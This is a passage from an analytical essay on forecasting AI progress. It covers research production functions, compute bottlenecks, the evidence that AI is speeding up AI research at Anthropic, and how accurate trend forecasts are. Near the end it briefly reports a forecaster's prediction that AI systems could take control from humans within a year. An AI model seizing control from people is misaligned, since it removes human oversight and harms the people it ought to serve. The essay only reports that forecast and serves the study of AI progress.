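The pace of software progress also tends to return to this level. When progress is faster than this, S rises so quickly that diminishing returns slow it down. When it is slower, growth in effort outweighs diminishing returns and the pace picks up. If inputs stop growing, S still rises, but its growth rate falls towards zero.

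Ho and Whitfill filled in the formula for OpenAI. Growth rates here are natural logarithms, so a rate of 1.3 means e^1.3, or 3.7x a year. They used 1.3 for compute, 0.85 for staff and 1.1 for efficiency, which is a gain of 3x a year. For ε they used 0.67, because they guessed that compute takes 59 to 75% of research spending, and in a competitive market an input's share of spending equals its weight in production. The returns follow by division:

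r = 1.1 ÷ (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.95

Efficiency keeps pace with compute only for particular values of r. If training compute grows as fast as experiment compute, the two rates are equal when

r = 1 ÷ [ε + (1 − ε) × (g_N ÷ g_K)]

If compute is the only input, or if staff grow as fast as compute, this condition is r = 1. With OpenAI's growth rates and an ε of 0.67, it is r = 1.13. If only labour mattered, it would be r = 1.53. The production function gives no reason to expect any of these values. With the same inputs, returns of 0.5 would produce an efficiency gain of 1.8x a year, and returns of 2 would produce 10x.

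The theory therefore supports a constant ratio between efficiency growth and compute growth much better than it supports equal growth rates. A forecaster who has measured a 3x efficiency gain during years of 4.6x compute growth has some reason to expect the same combination next year, if staffing also keeps up.

### What the time series can't identify

Ho and Whitfill's 0.95 depends on their choice of ε, and data on past growth can't be used to check that choice because researchers, compute and efficiency have all grown roughly exponentially. On a log scale each is roughly a straight line, and any straight line can be explained as a multiple of another or as a weighted sum of two others.

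*Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (2025) combines labour and computing resources in the same way as Ho and Whitfill but reaches a very different weight. It fits five decades of AI research output reasonably well with a weight of 0.2 on compute and 0.8 on labour. Its measure of output is broader than training efficiency, so the two results don't directly contradict each other, but the difference suggests that the question is still quite open.

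The table uses Ho and Whitfill's growth rates and sets r in each row so that the formula gives their figure of 3x a year for past efficiency gains. The last three columns show the yearly efficiency gain once growth has settled at a new rate. In the two columns where only compute changes, staff numbers keep growing 2.3x a year. In the last column, budgets stay flat, so staff numbers are constant and compute grows only with the 1.39x improvement in price.

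| Weight of compute (ε) | Returns (r) that fit the past | Compute growth halves | Compute stops growing | Budgets stop growing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85 | 1.7x | 1.0x | 1.3x |
| 0.67 | 0.95 | 2.0x | 1.3x | 1.2x |
| 0.2 | 1.17 | 2.6x | 2.2x | 1.1x |
| 0 | 1.29 | 3.0x | 3.0x | 1.0x |

All four rows fit the past equally well but differ on almost everything else. If compute stops growing, the efficiency gain could fade out completely or continue at 3x a year. The order of the rows reverses if budgets stop growing, because if people produced the past gains, future gains depend on hiring rather than chips.

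More compute may not allow more useful research. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) considers the possibility that research progress depends on the number of experiments a company can run near the scale of its best models. That number is research compute divided by the compute of a frontier training run, times a bonus for how well small experiments predict large ones. For example, if experiments at a thousandth of the frontier scale predict results at the frontier, the bonus is 1,000.

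When research and training compute grow together, the number of near-frontier experiments doesn't change, so past efficiency gains must have come entirely from labour. This has the same effect as setting ε to 0 in the formula above. If both kinds of compute slowed together, efficiency gains would continue at the same pace. A slowdown in research compute alone would still reduce efficiency gains, because researchers could run fewer near-frontier experiments.

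Better statistics wouldn't fully solve this, because the data are poor too. Ho and Whitfill also estimated returns by counting published papers, which gave central values above 1 for vision, reinforcement learning and language models, with very wide uncertainty. But a count of language papers misses work that language models borrow from other fields. The Transformer, for instance, uses connections between layers that computer vision researchers had popularised. Figures for a single company also miss outside research. Academic staff and compute have probably grown more slowly than those of AI companies, so including them would lower the measured growth of inputs and raise the estimated returns. For output, Ho and Whitfill had only an average rate of efficiency gain, so they had to assume the rate was constant.

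They also doubt that the formula works far outside the conditions Jones designed it for, an economy where research inputs grow by a few percent a year. It places no limit on how much research can happen in parallel. Under the formula, a sudden, large increase in the number of AI researchers would therefore produce almost instant progress, but in practice those researchers would still have to wait for experiments to finish.

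### A forecast with slower compute

Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on the top row of the table, where experiment compute is the only input to research. They chose this assumption partly because it is plausible and partly because it keeps the mathematics simple. Because the formula doesn't include labour, it also rules out a software-only takeoff, in which AI researchers keep accelerating software progress without more hardware. The forecast therefore assumes no such takeoff, and its results aren't evidence against one.

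They assume that time horizon depends only on effective compute. If a 1% rise in effective compute raises the horizon by γ%, then

growth of time horizon = γ × (growth of training compute + growth of efficiency)

With compute as the only research input, efficiency grows at r times the rate of experiment compute. If training and experiments each take a constant share of total compute, this becomes

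growth of time horizon = γ × (1 + r) × growth of total compute

Time horizon and total compute both grew at roughly constant rates from 2019 to 2025, so γ must have been constant as well. Halving the growth rate of compute would therefore halve the growth rate of time horizon, lengthening its doubling time from 7 months to 14. The forecast needs no separate estimate of γ or r, because the past ratio of horizon growth to compute growth already includes the effects of both.

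The paper tests one part of this chain. Among models in the same family, which share a training recipe, time horizon should rise with compute along a straight line on logarithmic axes, and the slope should be the same in other families. Whitfill and colleagues compared Meta's Llama 3.1 models with Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models, mostly by inferring time horizons from benchmark scores. They measured the Llama models on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does. After allowing for differences in level between families and benchmarks, a single slope explained 91% of the variation in 30 data points spanning about four orders of magnitude in compute. Correcting for models trained on too much or too little data for their size raised this to 95%.

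This is decent evidence that more training compute lengthens time horizons in a regular way. It has no bearing on whether experiment compute drives efficiency gains, the assumption that gives a compute slowdown such a large effect. The paper acknowledges that other models could also produce a constant slope and that two families are not decisive.

The slope gives some evidence that efficiency kept pace with compute in the past. Whitfill and colleagues estimated γ at about 0.45, and OpenAI's time horizon and compute grew at nearly the same rate. Together, these imply that effective compute grew about 2.2 times as fast as compute alone on a log scale, with software contributing roughly 55% of that growth.

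Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's own spending projections to 2030, which the news site The Information reported in September 2025, and assumed that compute per dollar would keep improving at its past rate. In their projection, OpenAI's compute grows at close to its historical pace until about 2028 and more slowly afterwards. A one-month time horizon at 50% reliability then arrives in 2033, instead of 2029 on the plain trend. At 80% reliability, it arrives 7 years later than on the plain trend. The delay is longer at 80% because systems reach a given horizon later at that reliability, so more of the remaining progress falls in the slow years.

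Two further calculations test how fragile this result is. The first allows for signs in the data that extra compute brings smaller gains at larger scale, which lengthens the delay in reaching a one-week horizon at 50% reliability from 2 years to 7. The second adds human researchers, with staff growing 1.6x a year. Halving compute growth would then slow the growth of time horizons by about 45%, instead of the 50% in the main result. However, this calculation mistakenly gives labour the weight of 0.67 that Ho and Whitfill had estimated for compute. With the weights corrected and compute growing at 1.3, the slowdown is about 47%.

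The paper also assumes that efficiency gains adjust to slower compute within months. That depends on λ, which growth at a steady rate can't reveal, because it depends only on the ratio of λ to β. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) notes the same difficulty for the economy as a whole. Near the steady rate, the time needed to close half of the gap is

half-life = ln 2 ÷ (λ × growth rate of effort)

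With a λ of 1 and effort growing at 1.3, this is about 6 months. With a λ of 0.4, which *GATE* uses to derive its default for diminishing returns, it is 16 months, and 32 months once effort is growing half as fast. Efficiency gains could then stay above their new long-run rate for several years, which would shorten the delays.

Whitfill and colleagues call the scenario primarily illustrative, and its dates depend on one company's spending plans. The assumption of constant growth is also questionable, because time horizons have been doubling faster since 2024. If compute growth didn't speed up to match, the proportional relationship between the two had already begun to fail.

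### Whether AI labour could replace lost compute growth

The economic argument that efficiency and compute grow at equal rates supports Johnson's view that efficiency gains will slow when compute growth does. If efficiency has kept pace because both depend on growing budgets, its growth should also slow when budgets grow more slowly. A forecaster can't use that argument to justify equal rates and then hold the efficiency rate fixed while compute growth falls.

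The usual reply is that AI systems will do the research. In the production function, more labour can make up for less compute, but how much more depends heavily on ε, the weight on compute. With Ho and Whitfill's value of 0.67, keeping efficiency gains at 3x a year after compute growth halves would require labour to grow about 9x a year instead of 2.3x. If compute stopped growing, labour would have to grow 33x a year. With an ε of 0.2, labour growth of about 3x a year would be enough in both cases.

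AI labour can grow faster than a human workforce, but AI researchers need compute to run on. Suppose AI does all of the research, and the number of AI researchers grows with both that compute and the efficiency of the software. With an ε of 0.67 and compute growing at half its past rate, the formula gives a long-run efficiency gain of about 2.5x a year, compared with 2x from human hiring and the original 3x. The switch to AI researchers would also speed up progress temporarily, because the amount of labour would jump.

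If compute stops growing, software progress depends on whether the feedback from efficiency to labour can sustain itself. More efficient software lets more AI researchers run on the same compute, and they find further improvements, but each improvement is harder to find than the last. Progress accelerates if (1 − ε) × r is above 1 and fades if it is below. Ho and Whitfill's numbers give 0.32, and even their higher estimates from paper counts fall below 1 after the same correction for compute. Davidson's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* (2025) illustrates how, if labour can't fully substitute for compute, even unlimited AI labour might speed up software progress only about 30-fold.

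Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that software progress could plausibly keep accelerating on fixed hardware, partly because better algorithms have historically let experiments use less compute, so the same chips can run more of them. This effect was already present while researchers were making the gains that Ho and Whitfill measured. Counting it in the past inputs lowers the estimate of returns that fits the same history from 0.95 to 0.58. The lower returns offset the effect of running more experiments in the future, so the formula gives the same forecast as before. The savings would strengthen the case for acceleration only if future algorithms reduced the compute per experiment by more than past ones did.

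A lower weight on compute would help Forethought's case much more. With a weight of 0.2, (1 − ε) × r is 0.94, and it rises to 1.29 if labour alone produced the past gains. The same few years of growth are therefore consistent both with efficiency gains that fade once compute stops growing and with gains that accelerate even after it stops.

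## Whether AI is already speeding up AI research

The AI 2027 forecast also assumes that AI will speed up software progress. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Jurkovic had almost no measurements when they chose their progress multipliers in early 2025. By November 2026, researchers had published controlled trials, staff surveys, company statistics and an outside review of Anthropic's internal data. Most of these measure how quickly people write code or finish separate tasks, and that speed can increase far more than the pace of research.

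### Faster coding and Amdahl's law

Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, gives the speedup of a whole job when only part of it gets faster:

overall speedup = 1 ÷ [(1 − p) + p ÷ s]

Here p is the share of the original time that the faster part took, and s is how many times faster that part now runs. Suppose coding takes half of a research project and AI makes it 52 times as fast. The whole project then runs 1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 ÷ 52), or about 1.96, times as fast. Even if coding took no time, the project would run only twice as fast. AI 2027 assigns the superhuman coder a multiplier of five. To make the whole project five times as fast, AI would have to remove 80% of the original time.

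Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that human code review became a bottleneck as the company's model, Claude, produced more and more code, and that staff now come up with far more projects than the company can pursue.

Amdahl's law assumes that a project always needs the same mix of work. In practice researchers can change the mix, for instance by having AI write extra tools that save them effort elsewhere. Economists describe how easily one input replaces another with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If one input becomes 1% cheaper relative to another, a company that minimises its costs will use about σ% more of it relative to the other. Inputs with a σ below 1 are complements, and inputs with a σ above 1 are substitutes. Amdahl's law then becomes a special case, with σ = 0, of

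overall speedup = [(1 − p) + p × s^(σ−1)]^(1 ÷ (σ−1))

For a 52-fold speedup in half of the work, this gives:

| σ between coding and other work | Overall speedup |
|---|---|
| 0 (Amdahl's law) | 1.96x |
| 0.5 | 3.1x |
| 1 | 7.2x |
| 2 | 26.5x |

The same improvement in coding could therefore double the pace of research or multiply it by 26. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) assumes in its economic model that σ between research tasks is between 0 and 1. In that range, running more copies of the same AI helps less and less, because the tasks that only humans can do limit the overall pace. A more capable AI helps by taking over some of those tasks.

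### Whether labour can replace experiment compute

Research also needs chips for experiments, and AI that writes code faster doesn't supply more of them. The research production function in the previous section fixes σ between labour and compute at 1. The general form is

research effort = [ε × K^((σ−1) ÷ σ) + (1 − ε) × N^((σ−1) ÷ σ)]^(σ ÷ (σ−1))

where K is experiment compute, N is research labour and ε is the weight of compute, with both inputs set to 1 at the start. With Ho and Whitfill's weight of 0.67 and no change in compute, more labour raises research effort by these amounts:

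| σ between labour and compute | Ten times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1x | 1x |
| 0.5 | 1.4x | 1.5x |
| 1 | 2.1x | No limit |
| 2.58 | 3.2x | No limit |

The value of 2.58 comes from *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, in which Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate σ from 27 yearly observations across OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over that time. If companies can easily replace people with compute, they should have shifted strongly towards compute, and in the data they did.

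Whitfill and Wu got the opposite result from the same data when they counted near-frontier experiments instead of raw compute. Frontier models grew so quickly that each such experiment became more expensive relative to wages, even as compute got cheaper. Their estimate of σ was then −0.10, which is impossible in the model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is truly zero, extra researchers, human or AI, achieve nothing without more experiments.

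Neither number deserves much trust. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training. If the true ratio was different but constant, the results wouldn't be biased, but if it changed over time, they could be. The assumption also puts training compute on both sides of the second regression, so the −0.10 reflects only how headcount moved with prices. Headcounts included operations and product staff, and many wage figures came from sources such as job postings.

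*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), which Whitfill and Wu co-authored, calls these findings inconclusive. Earlier work had picked a value for σ. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022), for example, assumes a σ of 1 between compute and human scientists, then checks how well that assumption holds up.

The value of σ matters most for a software-only takeoff. If σ is above 1, AI labour could keep accelerating progress on fixed hardware, as long as new ideas don't become too hard to find. If σ is below 1, progress could accelerate without limit only if a fixed number of human researchers could also have made it do so, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

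### Trials of developer productivity

A randomised trial avoids these modelling problems by comparing work done with and without AI. In early 2025, METR ran one with experienced open-source developers, randomly allowing or forbidding AI on each task. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%).

METR (2026) repeated the experiment with later tools. Developers who returned from the original study took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. An 18% reduction makes them about 1.2 times as fast. Newly recruited developers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both results are compatible with no speedup.

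METR nevertheless thinks AI probably sped these developers up, and by more than the raw numbers show. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), some developers declined to take part, or kept certain tasks out of the study, because they expected AI to make that work much faster. Many also ran several AI agents on different tasks at once, so time per task no longer measured their output. METR now considers this trial design unreliable. The trials also covered open-source programming, so turning even a clean result into a progress multiplier would require further assumptions.

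Survey estimates are larger. Cunningham and colleagues cite a METR survey from May 2026 in which technical workers reported being 1.4 to 2 times as productive with AI. But METR's own trials had shown that developers' estimates of their speedup can be quite wrong, so the survey can't replace the experiment.

### Anthropic's own figures

Anthropic has published more about AI's effect on its own research than most of its competitors, and its headline numbers are much higher. In the second quarter of 2026, its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic acknowledges that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it counts lines of code regardless of their value. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent claimed to produce about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without any AI, though Anthropic expected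 the true figure to be somewhat lower.

METR had already criticised Anthropic for relying on an internal survey of this kind. In a May review of the company's February risk report, METR (2026) found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. Its reasons included the sample size, the coarseness and framing of the questions, and the difficulty of judging one's own speedup.

Anthropic also gives each new model the same programming test. The model receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make that code run as fast as possible while passing correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 achieved an average speedup of about 3x. By April 2026, Mythos Preview reached about 52x. Anthropic estimates that a skilled human would need four to eight hours to reach 4x.

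The test stayed the same, so its results are useful for comparing models, but the 52x figure is weak evidence of how much AI speeds up research. It depends on how inefficient the starting code was, and Anthropic warns against reading it as a real-world training speedup. The task also has a fixed goal and a score that a computer can check, and AI is strongest at tasks of this kind. As the example above shows, even a true 52-fold speedup in half of the work would not quite double the overall pace if the other half went no faster.

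Another experiment tested whether Claude can choose the next step in a research project. Anthropic found 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, and asked models to suggest the next step from the work up to that point. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged the answers. It rated the best model's suggestion above the human's 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Cunningham and colleagues cite this result as evidence that AI is becoming more useful in research, but Anthropic had picked those moments because the researchers had made mistakes. In another 127 moments, when the human's next step had been good, the judge rated the models' suggestions higher only about 20% of the time.

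In September 2026, Anthropic introduced an R&D Automation Index, which tracks how much of its AI research and development Claude performs. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, no AI involvement, to AL5, full autonomy. At AL4, AI completes most of a task from a short instruction while a human supervises. Anthropic examined internal work records, including Slack messages, and put 26% of the work at AL4 in August, up from under 1% in February. More than 90% was at AL3 or above, where AI at least collaborates closely with a human, and none was at AL5.

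The index measures who does the work, not how quickly it gets done. If the 26% took no time and nothing else changed, Amdahl's law would give an overall speedup of only 1.35x. AI also helps with most of the other work, so the real speedup could be higher, but the index alone can't show by how much.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic said publicly in its August report that AI had sped up its research considerably overall, though less than twofold. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2, and it considered a higher figure plausible. METR, which read the private version, calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's July models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

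### METR's review of Anthropic

The most direct evidence so far comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small METR team spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's benchmark results, training compute and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's overall range as 1.3x to 3x.

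The estimate rests mainly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR's result that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5x to 2.8x. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused this. It tentatively guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR thinks other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

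METR's figure of 2x describes overall progress, including progress from compute, but the formula from the AI 2027 model can convert it to a progress multiplier. If software and compute each contribute half and compute growth hasn't changed, doubling the overall pace requires software progress to run three times as fast as before. Without the 80% of the speedup that METR attributes to AI, the overall pace would be 1.2x and software progress would run 1.4 times as fast. The multiplier is therefore 3 ÷ 1.4, or about 2.1. It changes little with the software share, from 2.3 at 42% to 2.0 at 60%. METR's overall range of 1.3x to 3x corresponds to multipliers of about 1.4 to 2.8.

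A multiplier of 2.1 would be well above AI 2027's 1.5 for early 2026. It would also count against the view that labour and compute are strong complements. With an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.5 and a compute weight of 0.67, even unlimited labour couldn't multiply research effort by more than 1.5. Reaching 2.1 would require easier substitution, a lower weight on compute, or AI that makes experiments more informative.

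However, the estimate depends on how the data are analyzed. Lorica reports that it ranges from 1.1x to 2.9x depending on how METR treats the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4x when models from other companies are included. It also depends on a few very recent models. Anthropic's documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model gave an acceleration of 1.7x, and METR got a higher figure because it added models that Anthropic hadn't released. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts the higher figure but grants that public models alone could fit a single jump with Mythos and no lasting change in the rate.

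METR says it might also be overestimating the speedup because the index covers tasks whose results are easy to check and because the earlier pace used for comparison may have been unusually slow. METR gave almost no weight to informal Slack polls in which staff claimed to be about 12 times as productive with the newest internal model. Staff had answered with little thought, and one person's speedup doesn't translate directly into a speedup for the company.

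Outsiders can't check most of this because Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Much of that evidence was also open to several interpretations. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to verify, but argued that revealing what drives the speedup could help other developers go faster. He agreed that AI is speeding up the company's research but said it is hard to know exactly how much.

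The 2x figure is therefore the best available estimate for one company over one year. It is much better evidence than a staff survey, but the part that matters most for claim (c), the 80% attributed to AI, is a guess that readers cannot check.

### The trend across companies

If AI were already speeding up research throughout the industry, one might expect capabilities to be rising faster everywhere. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which grew out of the Rosetta Stone work by Ho and colleagues, shows only an earlier acceleration. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimates that the best score rose about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before. With data to September 2026, Epoch AI puts the rate since September 2024 at 14 points a year, so the pace of the best public models has held roughly steady since that one increase.

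AI assistance is a poor explanation for the 2024 increase. Popst, a commenter on the Alignment Forum, points out that the increase came at least 18 months before coding tools such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5-Codex, which he believes were the first to give researchers at AI companies any real speedup. He suggests that companies were instead expanding new and costly training methods from a very low starting point. Reinforcement learning for reasoning fits this description, and Kokotajlo leaned towards it as a one-off cause of the faster growth in time horizons. The extra compute that reasoning models use to answer questions would also have raised scores.

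This history also weakens the case for attributing Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI. In 2024, the industry's pace nearly doubled with little or no help from AI, and the increase METR found at Anthropic is about the same size. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but a new training method or better data could also explain it.

Combined growth can also accelerate when no single company's growth does. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, shows this with revenue. The combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2x in 2024, 4.7x in 2025 and at a yearly rate of 8x in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing 3–4x a year and Anthropic about 10x, so the total grew faster largely because Anthropic's share of it increased. The best score on a capability index can rise faster for a similar reason, when a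 company that was already improving quickly takes the lead.

But a steady trend doesn't prove that AI isn't helping. If ideas are getting harder to find, research effort has to keep growing to maintain the pace, and AI may be supplying part of that growth. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* describes an analysis by Luis Garicano and Alex Imas in which AI progress has sped up while each unit of it has become more expensive. The public index also leaves out the unreleased models that raised METR's estimate, so both findings could be correct.

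### Compounding or a one-off gain

Because of diminishing returns, a permanent doubling of research effort on its own speeds up progress only temporarily. If returns to research are 1 and efficiency was already growing 3x a year, efficiency eventually ends up twice as high as it would otherwise have been, a lead of less than eight months. For progress to keep accelerating, each improvement in AI has to increase research effort enough to produce a further improvement at least as large.

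Cunningham and colleagues turn this into a test. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if better AI alone can keep speeding up progress, with no growth in staff or compute. The strength of the feedback is

feedback strength = returns to research × gain in research effort per ECI point × 6.5

and it has to exceed 1. The 6.5 is the number of ECI points that a model gains when effective compute rises by a factor of e, about 2.7. Cunningham and colleagues set the returns at 1, since efficiency and research inputs had both grown about 3x a year. One more ECI point would then have to raise research effort by about 15%.

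To estimate the actual gain, they compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They assumed that AI gave no speedup with the first model and a fourfold speedup with the second. The fourfold figure came from Anthropic's staff poll, and they considered it very likely too high. On these assumptions, the speedup grows by about 9% per point, which gives a feedback strength of 0.56. They concluded that feedback was "not currently strong enough" for a self-sustaining acceleration but appeared to be getting stronger.

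The result depends heavily on two of the numbers used. Ho's best guess for the efficiency gain, including post-training, was 10x a year instead of 3x. With the same growth in research inputs, this would raise the returns to 2.1. The fourfold speedup applies to people's work, but research effort also depends on compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay is about a third of the cost of developing a model. If labour has a weight of one third and σ is 1, a fourfold rise in labour multiplies research effort by only 1.6.

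| Past efficiency gain per year | Speedup applies to all research effort | Speedup applies to labour only |
|---|---|---|
| 3x | 0.56 | 0.19 |
| 10x | 1.18 | 0.39 |

The higher efficiency figure would reverse the conclusion if the fourfold speedup applied to everything. But applying the speedup only to labour is more realistic, and both results are then well below 1. The futurist Ramez Naam finds a similar shortfall in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, estimating that feedback would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. None of this contradicts METR, because feedback that can't sustain itself can still double the pace of progress while companies keep adding chips and staff.

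Naam's other arguments come partly from OpenAI's data on how well its models perform real research tasks. According to Noahpinion's summary, he concluded in September 2026 that AI could still automate only short stretches of the research process and that progress showed no sign of accelerating. METR's report, published two months later, weakens the second conclusion but fits well with the first. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI mostly assists researchers and makes few contributions on its own, though short automated tasks can evidently add up to a sizeable speedup.

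Naam also doubts that companies can make up for the weak feedback by running more copies of their AI models. *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* reviews experiments in which extra agents finished many tasks sooner but quickly stopped helping on harder problems. Naam admits that such experiments are few. If they are representative, timeline models that treat a million copies of an AI as a million extra researchers greatly overestimate how much the copies would speed up research.

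Some of the present speedup may also be unrepeatable. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI's statement that the share of its research compute running internal coding models grew 100-fold in six months. That share must have started at 1% or less, so it can't grow 100-fold again. They also describe how progress can come in spurts if AI improves only some parts of training. For example, if the software that runs on the chips is 50% efficient, AI can at most double that efficiency. Further progress then depends on the parts that AI hasn't sped up.

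Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* predicts more generally that friction will grow as companies add agents and compute, so progress will look closer to linear than exponential. On this view AI becomes central to research and models keep getting much better, but each generation doesn't arrive faster than the last. Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* considers AI 2027's projected rise in the speed of AI research, from double to 100 times, very unlikely.

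People who expect compounding think such estimates describe a stage that will soon end. Cunningham and colleagues themselves expect each new ECI point to add more to research effort than earlier ones did, since going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, quoted in Noahpinion, compares AI research to mathematics, where models went from failing at simple sums to solving famous open problems within a few years. He argues that both fields reward persistence and contain many easy discoveries that nobody has had time to make. Anthropic says most AI progress is incremental, so a model with poor judgement about which problems matter could still speed up most of the work.

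METR's report made several forecasters more confident of this. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi reports that the AI Futures Project moved its dates earlier and that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano predicted AI systems could take control from humans within 6 to 12 months. Thezvi puts the chance that AI fully automates AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. These forecasts assume that the recent acceleration will keep building, for which METR has weaker evidence than for the speedup itself. METR saw no major obstacle in algorithms, compute or data to continued progress over the next 12 months. But its view of the possible obstacles changed several times during the review, and Infobae reports that METR has no confidence in this conclusion.

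## What evidence would justify high confidence

Forecasters can predict quite a lot about a technology's future from a steady past rate of improvement alone. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) measured how accurate such forecasts are, using cost records for 53 technologies ranging from milk production to DNA sequencing. For each technology, they made forecasts from every possible past date by extending the trend of the previous five years. They then compared the resulting 6,391 forecasts, which reached up to 20 years ahead, with the actual costs.

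### What a steady trend supports

Their model assumes that the logarithm of cost changes each year by a constant average amount plus a random shock. Shocks accumulate, so a bad year sets the technology back permanently instead of cancelling out later. The variance of the forecast error is then roughly

K² × (τ + τ² ÷ m)

Here K is the typical size of a yearly shock, τ is the number of years ahead, and m is the number of past yearly changes used to estimate the trend. The first term inside the brackets comes from future shocks, and the second comes from error in the estimated rate, which has a larger effect the longer a forecaster applies that rate.

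Suppose training efficiency has improved 3x a year for ten years and K is 0.5, so that the yearly gain falls between about 1.8x and 4.9x in two years out of three. The central forecast for the next five years is a gain of 3^5, or 243x. The variance of the gain's natural log is 0.25 × (5 + 25 ÷ 10) = 1.875, so the standard deviation is 1.37. That corresponds to a factor of e^1.37, or about 3.9, which gives a one-standard-deviation range of roughly 60x to 950x.

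The K of 0.5 is only an illustration, because an average rate like Ho and Whitfill's can't show how much efficiency gains vary from year to year. Farmer and Lafond found that faster-improving technologies also have larger shocks. Their two fitted curves imply a K of 0.54 or 0.86 for a technology improving 3x a year, a rate slightly higher than any in their data.

The simple formula also leaves out two sources of error. A forecaster has to estimate K from the same few years of data, which multiplies the variance by (m − 1) ÷ (m − 3). Shocks also partly carry over from one year to the next, and the actual squared errors were about twice what the model predicted without this. Adding both to the example gives these approximate results:

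| Assumptions | One standard deviation, five years ahead |
|---|---|
| K of 0.5, known exactly, with independent shocks | 3.9x either way |
| K estimated from the same ten years | 4.7x |
| Shocks that also carry over | 7.5x |
| The same, with a K of 0.86 | 32x |

These factors have a modest effect on forecast dates. If compute grows 4.6x a year and efficiency 3x, effective compute grows nearly 14x a year, so an error of 3.9x shifts a date by about six months, 7.5x by about nine months, and 32x by about 16 months. A forecaster with ten years of good data could therefore be fairly confident in extending an efficiency trend for five years, provided the trend behaves like those in Farmer and Lafond's sample.

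Ten good years of data are hard to find, however. Estimates based on language-model loss cover about ten years, but the benchmark-based estimates cover only a few, and some of Scher's trends cover only a few months. With three yearly changes or fewer, the expected squared error in the full formula is not finite. Farmer and Lafond also found that their forecasts kept improving as they used more past data, up to the 16 years they could test. If AI trends are similar, a forecaster shouldn't give much extra weight to a recent burst of progress.

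Their sample also makes trend forecasting look somewhat better than it is. They started with 66 technologies and removed 13 whose improvement over the whole record was not statistically significant, including nuclear electricity, which became more expensive. Someone making a forecast at the time couldn't have known which technologies to leave out. But experts also did badly on nuclear power, with forecasts of its cost in the United States that were too low by a factor of about three for several decades.

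Another problem is that AI performance is not a stable unit, because developers keep adding abilities that the old tests don't measure. Television sets have also changed over the decades, whereas a kilowatt-hour of electricity has stayed the same.

A time trend also doesn't show what drives the improvement. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compares forecasts based on time with the usual alternative, forecasts based on cumulative production. When one forecast was too optimistic, the other usually was too, by a similar amount. If production grows exponentially, the two methods give the same forecast, so the success of either one doesn't show what would happen if production levelled off. The same problem applies to efficiency and compute. Farmer and Lafond's error formula can therefore support an efficiency forecast for years in which compute and research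 staff keep growing as before, but not for years in which that growth slows or AI takes over the research.

### Cotra's cautious estimate

A low estimate can be a serious error even when the evidence is weak. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Scott Alexander concludes that the low estimate of algorithmic progress in Cotra's 2020 report on biological anchors was the largest error in a forecast that otherwise held up well.

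Cotra wrote that she had spent less time on this input than on any other main input. She relied mainly on Hernandez and Brown's finding that the compute needed to match AlexNet halved every 16 months. She also noted that the time software took to solve a standard set of optimisation problems on fixed hardware had halved every 13 months between 1996 and 2017. A colleague's summary of an older study gave halving times of 13 to 36 months.

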